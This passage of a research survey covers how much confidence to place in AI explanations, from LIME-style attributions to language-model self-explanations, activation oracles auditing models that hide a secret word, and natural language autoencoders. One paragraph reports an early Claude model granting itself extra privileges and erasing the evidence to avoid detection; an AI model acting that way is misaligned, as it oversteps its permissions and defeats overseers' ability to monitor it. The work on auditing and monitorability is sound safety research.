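| Adult income | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Telescope signals (MAGIC) | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.92 |

In tests by Chugh and colleagues, EAGLE was the most stable method on four datasets and the second most stable on the other two. BayesLIME was no more stable than LIME on the four tabular datasets, although Slack and colleagues had found their methods 53% more stable on average. Slack and colleagues measured stability by making small changes to the input, whereas Chugh and colleagues repeated the explanation of the same input.

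EAGLE also needed only 310 to 390 perturbations to reduce its uncertainty as much as BayesLIME did with 500. It is still slow compared with LIME. With 500 perturbations, it took 8.2 seconds to explain one case from the criminal records, while BayesLIME took 14.6 seconds and LIME took 0.1.

The main experiments measure stability and how quickly the uncertainty shrinks, but not whether the intervals contain the right value. The paper's mathematical guarantee is that the number of perturbations needed grows in proportion to the number of features, and with the square of the precision required. This guarantee assumes that the model's outputs follow a linear rule plus noise, which leaves out the misfit that can make LIME's scores unfaithful. Measured uncertainty can also fall without new evidence. When Chugh and colleagues strengthened the prior, EAGLE's posterior became more concentrated, but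 past a certain point its explanations became less consistent on three of the four tabular datasets.

### Whether attributions reveal the model's confidence

Even without an interval, an attribution might give some idea of how confident the model is in its prediction. If a model is confident that a film review is positive, words such as "dazzling" should score high for "positive" and low for "negative". The scores for the two classes should be closer together when the model is not confident.

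In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, Atanasova et al. (2020) used a test called confidence indication to measure how well word attribution scores predict a model's confidence. For tasks with two classes, they subtracted each word's score for the other class from its score for the predicted class, then added up the differences. For tasks with three classes, they used the largest, smallest and average differences. They then trained a logistic regression to predict the model's confidence from these values and measured its average error.

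The test used three types of model and three kinds of text: film reviews, tweets, and pairs of sentences where the model judges whether one follows from the other. Shapley value sampling, LIME and occlusion revealed the model's confidence best, which is unsurprising because all three compute their scores from changes in the model's output.

The size of the advantage depends on how the researchers handled the shortage of low-confidence cases. For a Transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) judging sentence pairs, predictions of the model's confidence were off by an average of 7 percentage points when based on Shapley sampling and 9 when based on random word scores. The random scores did almost as well because the model was nearly always very confident, so guessing the average was usually close. When the researchers repeated the low-confidence cases in the training data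 until all levels of confidence were equally common, the errors rose to 16 points for Shapley sampling and 28 for random scores. Shapley sampling therefore carries information about confidence, but its worst error was 44 points, so a reader would do much better to look at the model's stated confidence.

The same experiments show that this has little to do with explanation confidence. Atanasova and colleagues also tested faithfulness by masking the highest-scoring words. For the Transformer on sentence pairs, Shapley sampling did no better than random scores on this test, while some gradient-based methods did much better.

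### Calibrating the model before explaining it

LIME and SHAP estimate feature importance from a model's outputs on altered inputs, many of which look nothing like the training data. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, found that models are often badly calibrated on such inputs. If a model's confidence stays at 99% after most of an image is removed, the explanation will understate the importance of the removed parts.

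They show how this distorts estimates of which features matter most across a whole dataset. The predictive power of a set of features is the improvement in the model's loss when it sees those features instead of none, and it splits into three parts:

predictive power = baseline bias + information about the right answer − calibration error

The baseline bias depends on what the model predicts when every feature is hidden. Calibration error therefore makes a set of features look less useful than its information would allow.

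Their solution, ReCalX, adjusts the model's confidence according to how much of the input is missing. It divides the model's raw scores by a number called a temperature before converting them to probabilities. For example, raw scores of 2 and 0 for two classes give the first a probability of 88%, and a temperature of 2 reduces this to 73%. The ranking of the classes doesn't change, so the prediction stays the same. Ordinary temperature scaling uses one temperature for all inputs, while ReCalX learns a separate one for each level of perturbation, such as 0–10% or 10–20% of the features.

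In tests of one image model, the largest calibration error on perturbed inputs was 0.262, where zero is perfect. Ordinary temperature scaling raised it to 0.306, and ReCalX cut it to 0.008. A model that is well calibrated on normal inputs can therefore still be a poor source of data for LIME or SHAP.

To see whether the explanations improved as well, Decker and colleagues removed the features that SHAP ranked highest and retrained the model without them. If the ranking is good, the retrained model should do much worse. On an electricity price dataset, removing the top three features raised the loss by 33% with ReCalX and by 24% without it. On photographs, explanations with ReCalX also changed less when the input changed slightly.

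The retraining test shows that ReCalX is better at finding features that help predict the right answer. The original model may have relied on other features, so the result is weaker evidence of faithfulness to that model. For explanations of single predictions, Decker and colleagues prove a limit on how far miscalibration can distort the scores, but it is too loose to be useful. At 95% confidence, the limit on the average squared error is at least 4.9, while the error for Shapley values of a probability can never exceed 4. The experiments are therefore the better reason to recalibrate. ReCalX makes the scores more accurate, but it doesn't give users an estimate of how likely any particular explanation is to be right.

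### Explanations that guarantee a minimum confidence

Some explanation methods avoid estimation. A logical explanation, also called an abductive explanation, lists feature values that are enough to guarantee the model's prediction whatever values the other features take. The list is minimal, meaning that the guarantee would fail if any one value were removed. A solver proves both properties from the model's exact structure, so there is no sampling error or linear approximation.

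The guarantee covers the predicted class but not the model's confidence in it. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) gives an example from a dataset for predicting income. The model was 98% confident about one person, and five feature values were enough to guarantee its prediction. But for other possible people with those five values, the model's confidence could be as low as 51%. A reader who saw "98%" beside this explanation might wrongly conclude that the five values justify that much confidence.

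Chagas and colleagues let the user set a minimum confidence. Their algorithm starts with all the feature values and tries to remove them one at a time. After each removal, a solver finds the lowest confidence the model could have in its prediction given the remaining values. If this is below the minimum, the algorithm puts the value back. For the person in the example, it found an explanation with six values that guarantees at least 89% confidence.

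The method was tested on models made of many decision trees by explaining 100 cases from each class in four datasets. The table shows the averages for one of the two classes, with the strictest minimum tested.

| Dataset (number of features) | Length, ordinary | Confidence guaranteed | Length, with minimum | Confidence guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telescope signals (10) | 3.5 | 59% | 5.3 | 81% |
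| Adult income (14) | 4.9 | 58% | 6.7 | 84% |
| Mushrooms (22) | 3.3 | 62% | 8.0 | 99% |
| Spam emails (57) | 13.3 | 52% | 19.1 | 89% |

Chagas and colleagues call the increase in length modest because for spam it is only about 10% of the available features. But that means a reader has to go through 19 conditions instead of 13, and the mushroom explanations more than double in length. In 1% to 34% of cases, depending on the dataset and class, the algorithm found an equally short explanation with a stronger guarantee.

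The values listed in these explanations are certain to be enough for the prediction. But several different lists can be enough for the same prediction, so a list isn't necessarily why the model made that prediction. The guaranteed percentage is the model's own confidence, so it is only as trustworthy as the model's calibration.

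## Computational tests of language models' confidence in their own explanations

The simplest way to get a confidence for a self-explanation is to ask the model that wrote it how confident it is. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models*, Tanneru, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2023) tried this with InstructGPT, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all long since superseded. They also asked the same question repeatedly and measured how much the explanation changed.

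### Asking for a rating, and asking again

The test used 100 questions from each of five datasets, three of math word problems and two of common-sense questions. The model explained each answer either by listing the most important words in the question or by writing out the steps that led to the answer, called a chain of thought. It also had to give a confidence from 0 to 100. In one example, Jake has 17 peaches, 11 fewer than Steven. The model works out in three steps that Steven has 28, and gives each step 100% confidence.

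Verbalized confidence averaged 94.46% and was nearly always close to 100%, so it varied too little to separate good explanations from bad ones. The prompt for chains of thought asked the model how certain it was that its reasoning was correct, which is different from whether the explanation is faithful. A model can correctly explain an answer by adding 11 to 17 even if it found the answer in some other way.

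The second method ignores what the model says about itself. Tanneru and colleagues had a model paraphrase each question in ten ways, such as "How many peaches does Steven possess?", and collected an explanation for each. Separately, they asked the original question five times at a setting that makes the output vary. The confidence is the average agreement between the N new explanations and the original one:

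confidence = (1/N) × Σ agreement(new explanation i, original), summed over i = 1 to N

For lists of words, agreement is the share of the top three words that have the same rank in both lists. If the original list is "fewer, 17, peaches" and the new one is "fewer, peaches, 17", only the first word matches and the agreement is 1/3. For chains of thought, another model judges whether two steps say the same thing, and the formula is

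agreement(a, b) = (steps of a with a match in b + steps of b with a match in a) / (all steps in a and b)

If two of the three steps in one explanation have a match, and so do both steps in the other, the agreement is 4/5, or 0.8.

To test faithfulness, Tanneru and colleagues replaced the words a model had listed as important with synonyms, then checked whether its new list had the synonyms at the same ranks. They tested chains of thought by cutting them short. If the model gives the same answer however little of the chain it sees, the answer probably didn't depend on the chain. InstructGPT's explanations tended to be more faithful on datasets where they agreed more with one another, although one dataset was an exception for chains of thought.

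This is weak evidence for using agreement as a measure of confidence in an explanation. It compares averages across five datasets, but a user needs to know which of two explanations from the same system to believe. For word lists, the confidence measure and the faithfulness test are also nearly the same, since both check whether the ranking stays about the same after a small rewording. A model that always ranked words by the same faulty rule would score well on both.

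### Simulatability gain

Mayne and colleagues tested faithfulness on a much larger scale, with 18 models, including the frontier models of January 2026. They took 1,000 pairs of similar questions from each of seven datasets, covering health, employment, income, marketing and moral dilemmas. In six of the datasets, both questions in a pair come from existing entries and differ in at most two features, which avoids impossible cases. An earlier method that changed one feature at a time had produced a cancer patient in her thirties who reached menopause after 40.

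Five predictor models guess the answer to the second question, without and then with the tested model's explanation of its first answer. Mayne and colleagues call the share of the gap to perfect accuracy that the explanations close the normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, the explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 72.5% to 82.05%. The gain is 9.55 points out of a possible 27.5, so the NSG is 35%. Overall scores ranged from 11% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 37% for Gemma 3 4B. On the moral dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B scored −30%, which means that the predictors would have done better without the explanations.

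GPT-5.2 gave highly misleading explanations 7.7% of the time, meaning that all five predictors were wrong after reading them. Some predictors might have been wrong anyway, so the explanations didn't necessarily cause every error.

An explanation might also help a predictor just by being sensible, without reflecting the model's own reasons. To check this, Mayne and colleagues swapped each explanation for one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. For example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2 stressed that she was new, while Claude stressed that her pay was low for someone of her age and education. When the researchers changed her description to include a higher degree and more time at the company, GPT-5.2 changed its answer and Claude didn't. All five predictors correctly predicted both models' new answers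 when they saw each model's own explanation, and got both wrong when they saw the swapped ones.

Most swaps made much less difference. The GPT-5 models' own explanations closed 35.9% of the gap, and explanations from other families closed 31.7%. Across the five families, explanations from other families gave about 88% to 95% of the benefit of self-explanations. A high NSG is therefore only weak evidence that a model has described its own decision process. These results don't prove that self-explanations are generic, though, because models that give the same answer may often share the same reasons.

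### Verbalized confidence and faithfulness

Mayne and colleagues also had the models rate their confidence as high, medium or low. The table pools all 18 models, and the last column shows the result of applying the NSG formula to each group.

| Verbalized confidence | Share of predictions | Model's answer right | Predictors right without explanation | Predictors right with explanation | Share of gap closed |
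|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40% | 57% | 67.4% | 79.4% | 37% |
| Medium | 58% | 58% | 68.6% | 78.8% | 32% |
| Low | 2% | 68% | 59.4% | 63.9% | 11% |

The answers rated low were right most often, so the ratings were no use for judging the answers. But for all eight proprietary models, explanations that came with a high rating helped the predictors more than those with a medium rating. The gain for Claude Opus 4.5 was 16.8 points with high ratings and 8.9 with medium ones, and for GPT-5.2 it was 11.5 and 9.1. The ten open-weight models showed no consistent pattern, and for five of them the gain was larger with medium ratings.

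These ratings are hard to interpret as explanation confidence, because the prompt asked for "LOW/MEDIUM/HIGH" under the heading "confidence" without saying confidence in what, and a model could easily have taken it to mean confidence in the answer. The predictors' final accuracy was also nearly the same for explanations rated high (79.4%) and medium (78.8%). They gained more from the high-rated explanations largely because they started from a lower accuracy. A reader therefore learns almost nothing about how well an explanation will predict the model's behaviour from seeing "high" instead of "medium". A "low" rating is more informative, but the models seldom gave one.

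Firm wording might also explain part of the link. Without explanations, the predictors overestimated how often the model would change its answer. In cases where the answer stayed the same, gpt-oss-20b predicted a change 35% of the time without explanations and 18% of the time with them. A confident-sounding explanation could improve predictions by suggesting that the model will keep its answer, even if the reasons it gives are wrong.

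The results from 2023 and 2026 are compatible. The older models gave nearly every explanation the same rating, so their ratings could not have distinguished faithful explanations from unfaithful ones. The newer proprietary models divided most of their ratings between two categories, and the category they chose was slightly informative about whether an explanation was faithful. The two studies also used different rating scales, questions and tests of faithfulness, so they don't show that models have become better at judging their own explanations. Neither study found verbalized confidence that a system could show to users as the probability that an explanation is faithful.

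### Whether a model's words match its internal confidence

A model also conveys confidence through its wording, as when it writes that a patient "probably" has heart disease. Researchers call a match between this wording and the model's internal confidence "faithful calibration." The term is confusing here because it doesn't refer to whether an explanation is faithful. A model could express exactly how sure it is of a diagnosis and still misstate how it reached that diagnosis.

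Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, estimated internal confidence by generating 20 more responses to the same question and counting how many supported each claim. Another model scored how decisive the wording was, from 0 to 1. For a response with N claims, the match is

match = 1 − (1/N) × Σ |decisiveness − internal confidence|, summed over the claims

Suppose a response states one claim without hedging (a decisiveness of 1), and 12 of the 20 other responses support it. It introduces a second claim with "possibly" (a decisiveness of 0.5), and 10 of the 20 support that claim. The gaps between decisiveness and support are 0.4 and 0, which average 0.2, so the match is 0.8.

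Liu and colleagues measured how well the certainty a model expresses matches its internal confidence, giving equal weight to every level of internal confidence. On this scale, a model that always sounds certain scores 0.5. Without special instructions, the 16 models they tested averaged between 0.36 and 0.54 across ten datasets. Using the best of several short prompts for each dataset raised these averages to between 0.50 and 0.62.

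On trivia questions, GPT-4o mini scored 0.57 with a simple request to express uncertainty and 0.75 with a longer prompt that described the model as good at sensing its own uncertainty and gave examples of hedging phrases. A version with only the hedging phrases reached almost 0.7, so most of the improvement came from giving the model suitable words.

These prompts don't seem to work on reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, found that the same type of prompt left the average match almost unchanged. They also measured internal confidence in three ways: from the probabilities of possible next words, from the model's activations, and from how often the model repeated a step when regenerating it. The correlation between decisive wording and internal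 confidence was 0.63 by the first method but only 0.10 by the last. How well a model's words appear to match its internal confidence therefore depends heavily on the measure used.

Gani and colleagues also compared ordinary models with versions trained on long chains of thought. On graduate-level questions, this training lowered the average decisiveness of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.80 to 0.46, while its internal confidence, measured from activations, rose from 0.84 to 0.89. The match between the two fell from 0.82 to 0.53. The trained model's writing contained more hesitation and self-correction even though its measured confidence had not fallen, so people who read the chain of thought as an explanation could mistake its style for doubt.

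Other researchers have looked for information about accuracy that is present inside models but missing from their output. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, trained a linear model to predict, from the activations of Qwen2.5 7B, how often it would answer a question correctly. The predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with the actual success rate. They trained a second linear model to predict the confidence that Qwen would state. The two linear models used almost unrelated directions in the activations, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 (1 means the same direction, and 0 means unrelated).

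For each question, Miao and Ungar then used the model's activations to estimate the chance that its answer was right, and altered the activations until the verbalized confidence matched this estimate. On math problems, this cut the calibration error of Mistral 7B from 35.1 to 3.3 percentage points, and that of Qwen2.5 7B from 36.0 to 10.7. Both are small models, and it isn't clear that the method would work on much larger ones.

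The internal signals for confidence and accuracy were also more strongly opposed when the model solved the problem and rated its confidence in one response. Their cosine similarity was −0.63 at one layer, whereas it reached +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence. If the same thing happens with explanations, a system should ask for the explanation and its rating in separate requests.

Verbalized confidence still carries some information about whether an answer is right. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, studied how Gemma 3 27B rates its answers to trivia questions. They copied the activations at the line break just after a low-rated answer to the same place after a high-rated one. The second answer's rating fell, although the question and answer had not changed. The line break comes before the request for a rating, so the model must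 have assessed its answer before it reached that request. Its ratings had a calibration error of 0.12 and separated right answers from wrong ones moderately well (AUROC 0.71). These findings are consistent with Miao and Ungar's result if verbalized confidence uses only some of the information in the activations.

All of these signals concern the answer, so even measuring them perfectly would not reveal whether the explanation was faithful. Training a similar detector for explanations would require many explanations that researchers had already labelled as faithful or unfaithful.

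### What would count as calibrated explanation confidence

To measure calibration, researchers need an event they can check. One candidate is a predictor correctly guessing the model's answer to a similar question after reading the explanation. The system would give a probability for this event in advance, and researchers would test the calibration of these probabilities on questions they had not used to set the scale.

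Engineers could convert the ratings in the table into such probabilities, with 79% for both "high" and "medium" and 64% for "low". These would be calibrated for the pooled data, but they would barely distinguish the cases predictors got right from those they got wrong. The 79% alone would also overstate how much the explanations helped, because the predictors were right about 68% of the time without them. To avoid misleading people, a label would need to include both figures, for example: "With explanations like this one, predictors were right in 79 of 100 similar cases. Without them, they were right in 68."

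Another candidate is that the explanation isn't highly misleading. Since 7.7% of GPT-5.2's explanations are highly misleading, a system could state 92% confidence every time and be calibrated, but this wouldn't help anyone find the misleading ones.

Either scale would need rechecking for each new subject. The average NSG was 43% for diabetes predictions and 6% for moral dilemmas, so a confidence level that was accurate for diabetes predictions could be far too high for moral dilemmas.

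Researchers also disagree about which event to use because, as Mayne and colleagues point out, nobody can observe the true explanation in practice. The result of their own test depends on which model does the predicting, so an explanation that passes with one predictor can fail with another. Explanations raised Qwen3 32B's accuracy as a predictor from 65.0% to 76.9%, and GPT-5 mini's from 77.9% to 83.2%.

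A faithful explanation can also fail to predict a model's answers because the model is inconsistent. Even always predicting Qwen3 32B's most likely answer would close only 78% of the gap, since the model sometimes gives a different one. In one dilemma with five deaths on either side, GPT-5.2's explanation was that it had picked an option arbitrarily. That may have been faithful, but one answer to a similar question can't confirm it. Researchers would have to ask the question many times to see whether the choices varied.

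Some older tests come closer to a ground truth because researchers introduce a possible cause of the model's answer themselves. They add a hint to the question, such as a suggested answer, and check whether a model that follows the hint mentions it in its explanation. But frontier models now follow such hints less often, which leaves fewer cases to test, and the method covers only the causes that researchers think to introduce. Activation oracles are easier to check against a ground truth, because researchers know the secret word they trained into the model.

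## Computational tests of confidence in descriptions of a model's internal activity

### How an activation oracle works

An activation oracle is usually a copy of the model it describes, plus a small set of extra weights that engineers have trained to interpret activations. To use one, a researcher runs a prompt through the model under study, called the target. The researcher saves the target's activations at one layer (a stage of its processing) for the last ten tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The oracle gets its own prompt, with ten placeholders and a question such as "What is the secret word in this text?" At each placeholder, the software adds the saved activation h to the oracle's own activation r:

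new r = r + |r| × h / |h|

Here |r| and |h| are the lengths of the two activation vectors. The formula rescales h to the length of r, which keeps the result within the oracle's usual range. The oracle never receives the target's text.

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples with known answers. The oracles had to answer questions about the instructions a model received, answer yes-or-no questions such as whether a text expresses a positive sentiment, or supply the words just before or after the saved activation. This training teaches an oracle to answer but not to show how sure it is, and Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracles often answer even when their confidence is low.

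*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that many answers are too vague to disprove, and that oracles confidently make things up when pressed for specifics. Even a correct answer can be one that anyone could get from the transcript, because an oracle is trained to predict the text around an activation and may reconstruct that text and answer from it.

### Five confidence scores for a secret word

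The secret-word game avoids this problem because the target never writes the word. Torrielli and colleagues used it to test four oracles, two for Qwen models and two for Gemma models. Each oracle had twenty targets, each hiding a different word. Combining these with 100 prompts, such as "Hint me", and three wordings of the question to the oracle gave 6,000 answers per method for each oracle. A random guess from the list of words would be right one time in twenty.

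They compared five ways to get a confidence:

1. The oracle answers, then writes a number from 0 to 100.
2. The oracle answers, then the researchers offer it five ratings from "very low" to "very high" and record the probability it gives to "very high".
3. The researchers multiply the probabilities that the oracle gave to the tokens of its answer. If the word has two tokens with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, the confidence is 0.4.
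4. The oracle answers twenty times, and the confidence is the share of answers that name the most common word.
5. The researchers work out how probable each of the twenty possible words is as an answer, then rescale these probabilities to add up to 100%. The word with the highest share is the answer, and its share is the confidence.

The table gives the lowest and highest result across the four oracles.

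| Source of the confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error (ECE) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written number | 22–43% | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |
| Probability of "very high" | 22–43% | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
| Probability of the answer | 22–43% | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Agreement of twenty answers (temperature 1) | 22–43% | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Scores for a known list of words | 53–65% | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |

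The written number did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, much like the verbalized confidence of older models in their self-explanations. The oracle for Gemma-2-9B wrote "100" almost every time. The one for Qwen3.6-27B gave higher numbers on average to its wrong answers, and its AUROC was below 0.5. In one pair of answers about a model that was hiding "blue", it gave both the right and the wrong answer 100%, while agreement gave them 75% and 10%. The five ratings were somewhat more informative. The most likely rating was nearly always "very high", but its probability tended to be higher when the answer was right.

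Scoring a known list improved the answers as well as the confidence estimates. When the oracles wrote freely, at least 98% of their wrong answers named none of the twenty candidate words, and were instead "secret", "password", "yes" or blank. If an oracle gives "secret" a probability of 50%, "blue" 20% and the other nineteen candidates 5% between them, it will write "secret" and be wrong. Counting only the candidates gives "blue" a probability of 0.20 / 0.25, or 80%. In the tests, scoring the list found the hidden word in 32–48% of the cases where the written answer had named no candidate. For every oracle, at least 90% of the most confident half of the answers were right.

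These results depend on the hidden word always being one of the twenty on the list. If a model were hiding a word that the auditor hadn't thought of, the scores would still add up to 100%, and a wrong word could get high confidence.

### Why agreement needs the right temperature

Agreement doesn't require a list, but it depends on the temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are. Suppose an oracle answers "blue" 70% of the time and "green" 30% at a temperature of 1. It would answer "blue" 84% of the time at 0.5 and 60% at 2. Changing the temperature doesn't change the oracle's information about the word, so at most one of these figures can be the right confidence.

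| Temperature | ECE, Qwen3-8B | ECE, Qwen3.6-27B | ECE, Gemma-2-9B | ECE, Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| 1.0 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| 1.5 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| 2.0 | not tested | 0.08 | 0.05 | not tested |

At a temperature of 0.3, the oracles give the same answer so often that agreement is far higher than accuracy. The best temperature differs between oracles, so Torrielli and colleagues use examples with known answers to find the temperature at which average agreement equals accuracy. If an oracle is right 40% of the time and its answers agree 60% of the time, the temperature is too low.

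Five secret words with known answers were enough for this, although each word supplied 300 test cases. Ten answers per question gave most of the benefit of twenty. Raising the temperature can reduce accuracy. For Qwen3.6-27B, accuracy fell from 22.5% at a temperature of 1 to 17.2% at 2.

Agreement also can't recover the hidden word when the oracle never writes it, and in 44–64% of cases none of the twenty answers named it. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) uses agreement more cautiously, to filter out answers whose agreement rate is below a threshold, which doesn't require the rate to be a probability.

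### Advice for auditors

Torrielli and colleagues recommend a method for each situation an auditor might be in.

| | No examples with known answers | Some examples with known answers |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answers known | Score the list | Score the list |
| Possible answers unknown | Agreement at a temperature of 1 | Agreement at a tuned temperature, or the rescaled probability of the answer |

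Rescaling the probability of the answer requires one answer instead of twenty, but it may not carry over to new subjects. On Qwen3-8B, it cut the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.02 when the rescaling examples and the test used the same secret words. The error only fell from 0.17 to 0.13 when the test used new words, which is what an auditor looking for an unknown secret always faces. Some words are much easier to find than others; the same oracle found "moon" 83% of the time and "rock" 12%.

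Rescaling can make the written confidence number look well calibrated even when it predicts correctness little better than chance. On Qwen3-8B, rescaling cut the number's calibration error from 0.58 to 0.01 when the words were shared, but its AUROC stayed close to 0.5, the chance level.

The hardest case for an auditor is having neither a list of answers nor any known examples. Torrielli and colleagues consider this case the most important, because someone looking for a model's hidden objective doesn't know what it might be. They suggest using the scores only to decide which answers to check by hand first. Agreement and the probability of the answer both had an AUROC of at least 0.66 on every oracle, so a right answer would outrank a wrong one at least about two times in three.

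Real audits may be harder than these tests. Torrielli and colleagues chose the layer to read for three of the four oracles by testing which layer gave the most correct answers, and an auditor without examples with known answers couldn't do that. Counting how many of twenty answers are "blue" is also easy, but if the answers were sentences about a model's goals, someone would have to decide which ones mean the same thing.

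### How a natural language autoencoder works

A natural language autoencoder, the kind of tool that revealed Claude's planned rhyme, describes an activation without needing a question. It has two parts, both made from copies of the target model. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from those paragraphs alone.

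Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, first trained the verbalizer and the reconstructor on summaries that Claude had written of the text leading up to each activation. They then trained the two together. The reconstructor learned to reduce its error, and the verbalizer received a higher reward when that error was smaller. A penalty for drifting too far from the verbalizer's original style kept the text readable.

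They measured success by the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error of the reconstructions) / (average squared error from always guessing the mean activation)

The autoencoders scored 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 is perfect. Their training does not directly reward true statements or expressions of doubt. The verbalizer also first learned to imitate summaries, so it describes activations in the confident style of a document summary.

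Developers already use these texts to look for misbehaviour. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that found a way to give itself extra privileges on a computer and then removed the evidence. The autoencoder's text described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection. A reader would want to know how likely that particular claim is to be right.

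### Unsupported claims

Many of the claims in these texts have no basis in what the model was reading. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) had a language model split each text into separate claims and check them against the source passage. For four autoencoders released by Anthropic, the passage contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the claims. One passage gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The autoencoder correctly indicated that the passage was about someone's real name, but gave the names "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell".

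The same texts were still informative. Another model, given only the text, picked the true continuation of the source from ten options 97–99% of the time. It also correctly answered 79–86% of questions about the source's properties, such as its topic or tense.

An "unsupported" claim can still be true. For example, a description of Claude's plan to rhyme with "rabbit" could be true even though the word had not yet appeared in the source. For this reason, *How robust are natural language autoencoders* calls claims that don't fit the source "implausible" instead of "false". But a plan can't account for three invented surnames, and when a description gets checkable facts wrong, its claims about the model's hidden reasoning deserve suspicion too.

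More training doesn't seem to reduce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their rate stayed roughly flat during training. When Lek and colleagues retrained autoencoders for three open models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. Their alternative training method, Flow-NLA, slowed this increase but did not directly reward truth either.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found three signs that a claim is more likely to be true. First, claims about themes were right more often than claims about details. One description of a passage on Korean historical records got the general subject right but named a source that the passage never mentioned. Second, true claims were more likely to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Third, deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this measure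 was too noisy to judge single claims. None of the three is a calibrated probability, though recurrence resembles the agreement score for oracles and researchers could test it in the same way.

### A text with one false claim

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a good reconstruction shows only that a text contains enough information to identify the activation, not that the text is true. If they are right, developers cannot use the reconstruction score by itself as a measure of confidence in the explanation.

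*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested one released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B by comparing pairs of texts. The reconstructor produced an activation from each text, and the test recorded which was closer to the original activation. The correct text gave the closer reconstruction in all 320 comparisons with a text about another conversation. When it was compared with a copy of itself in which one claim had been falsified, it gave the closer reconstruction only 60.2% of the time. The 95% interval for that figure ran from 47% to 73%, so the result is compatible with guessing.

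In one example, the original text made nine claims, including that the user was asking about trademark compliance. The false copy changed only one word, "trademark" to "copyright". The reconstruction's error was measured as the angle between the rebuilt activation and the real one. On average, a change like this increased the error by 0.06 degrees, while a light paraphrase that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees, and a text about another conversation increased it by 23.86 degrees. Lightly rewording a text therefore increased the error more than making one of its claims false.

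In this test, Denamganaï assumed that the autoencoder's original text was true, but Lek and colleagues found that 93% of the claims from a released autoencoder for the same model lacked support. If the original claim was already false, the test compared two false claims, and a score near 50% would be expected. The changes in angle don't depend on this assumption. They show that a one-word change hardly affects the reconstruction, so the reconstruction could not be used to detect a one-word change that made a true text false.

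The test also covered only claims about the conversation, which a reader could check without any tool. Bazzani and Mossing tested something closer to an explanation of the model's behaviour. They showed Qwen3-8B thirty multiple-choice questions with a square beside the right option, followed by another with the square beside a wrong option. If Qwen chose the marked option but answered correctly without the mark, the mark had misled it. If it gave the same wrong answer both times, it had made a mistake unrelated to the mark.

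Claude Opus 4.8 then read the autoencoder's text and estimated the probability that the mark had misled Qwen. Researchers can test this form of explanation confidence because they can check whether the mark did mislead Qwen. The estimates got no better at separating the two cases after the first 100 of 500 training steps, and changes that improved the autoencoder on most other tests didn't help. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the mark.

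### One score for a whole text

These findings are a strong reason not to give a whole description a single confidence score. After the change to "copyright", eight of the nine claims are true, so a score based on the share of true claims would be 89%, even though the description as a whole is wrong about the user's legal problem. A score based on the probability that every claim is true would be low for almost any long text. For example, nine independent claims that are each 90% likely to be true have only a 39% chance of all being true.

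A separate confidence for each claim would be more useful. An auditor could then rely on "the user is asking about legal compliance" while treating "trademark" as a guess.

Even separate scores can reward vagueness, as Bazzani and Mossing found when they trained an autoencoder with penalties for false claims. For a passage announcing a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize, the ordinary autoencoder wrongly placed the event at Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The autoencoder penalized throughout training described an "academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation", which was safer but less informative. Applying the penalties only in a short final phase reduced false claims with much less vagueness. Developers who compare autoencoders by average confidence would therefore also need to measure how specific the claims are.

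### Scores for descriptions of features

Descriptions of sparse autoencoder features already come with a score. A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into a small number of features out of thousands or millions. Ideally, each feature responds to one kind of text, such as plural nouns. There are too many features for people to describe by hand, so a language model writes a short description of each one based on texts that strongly activate it. A second model then uses the description to predict where the feature will be active in other texts, and the score measures how accurate those predictions are.

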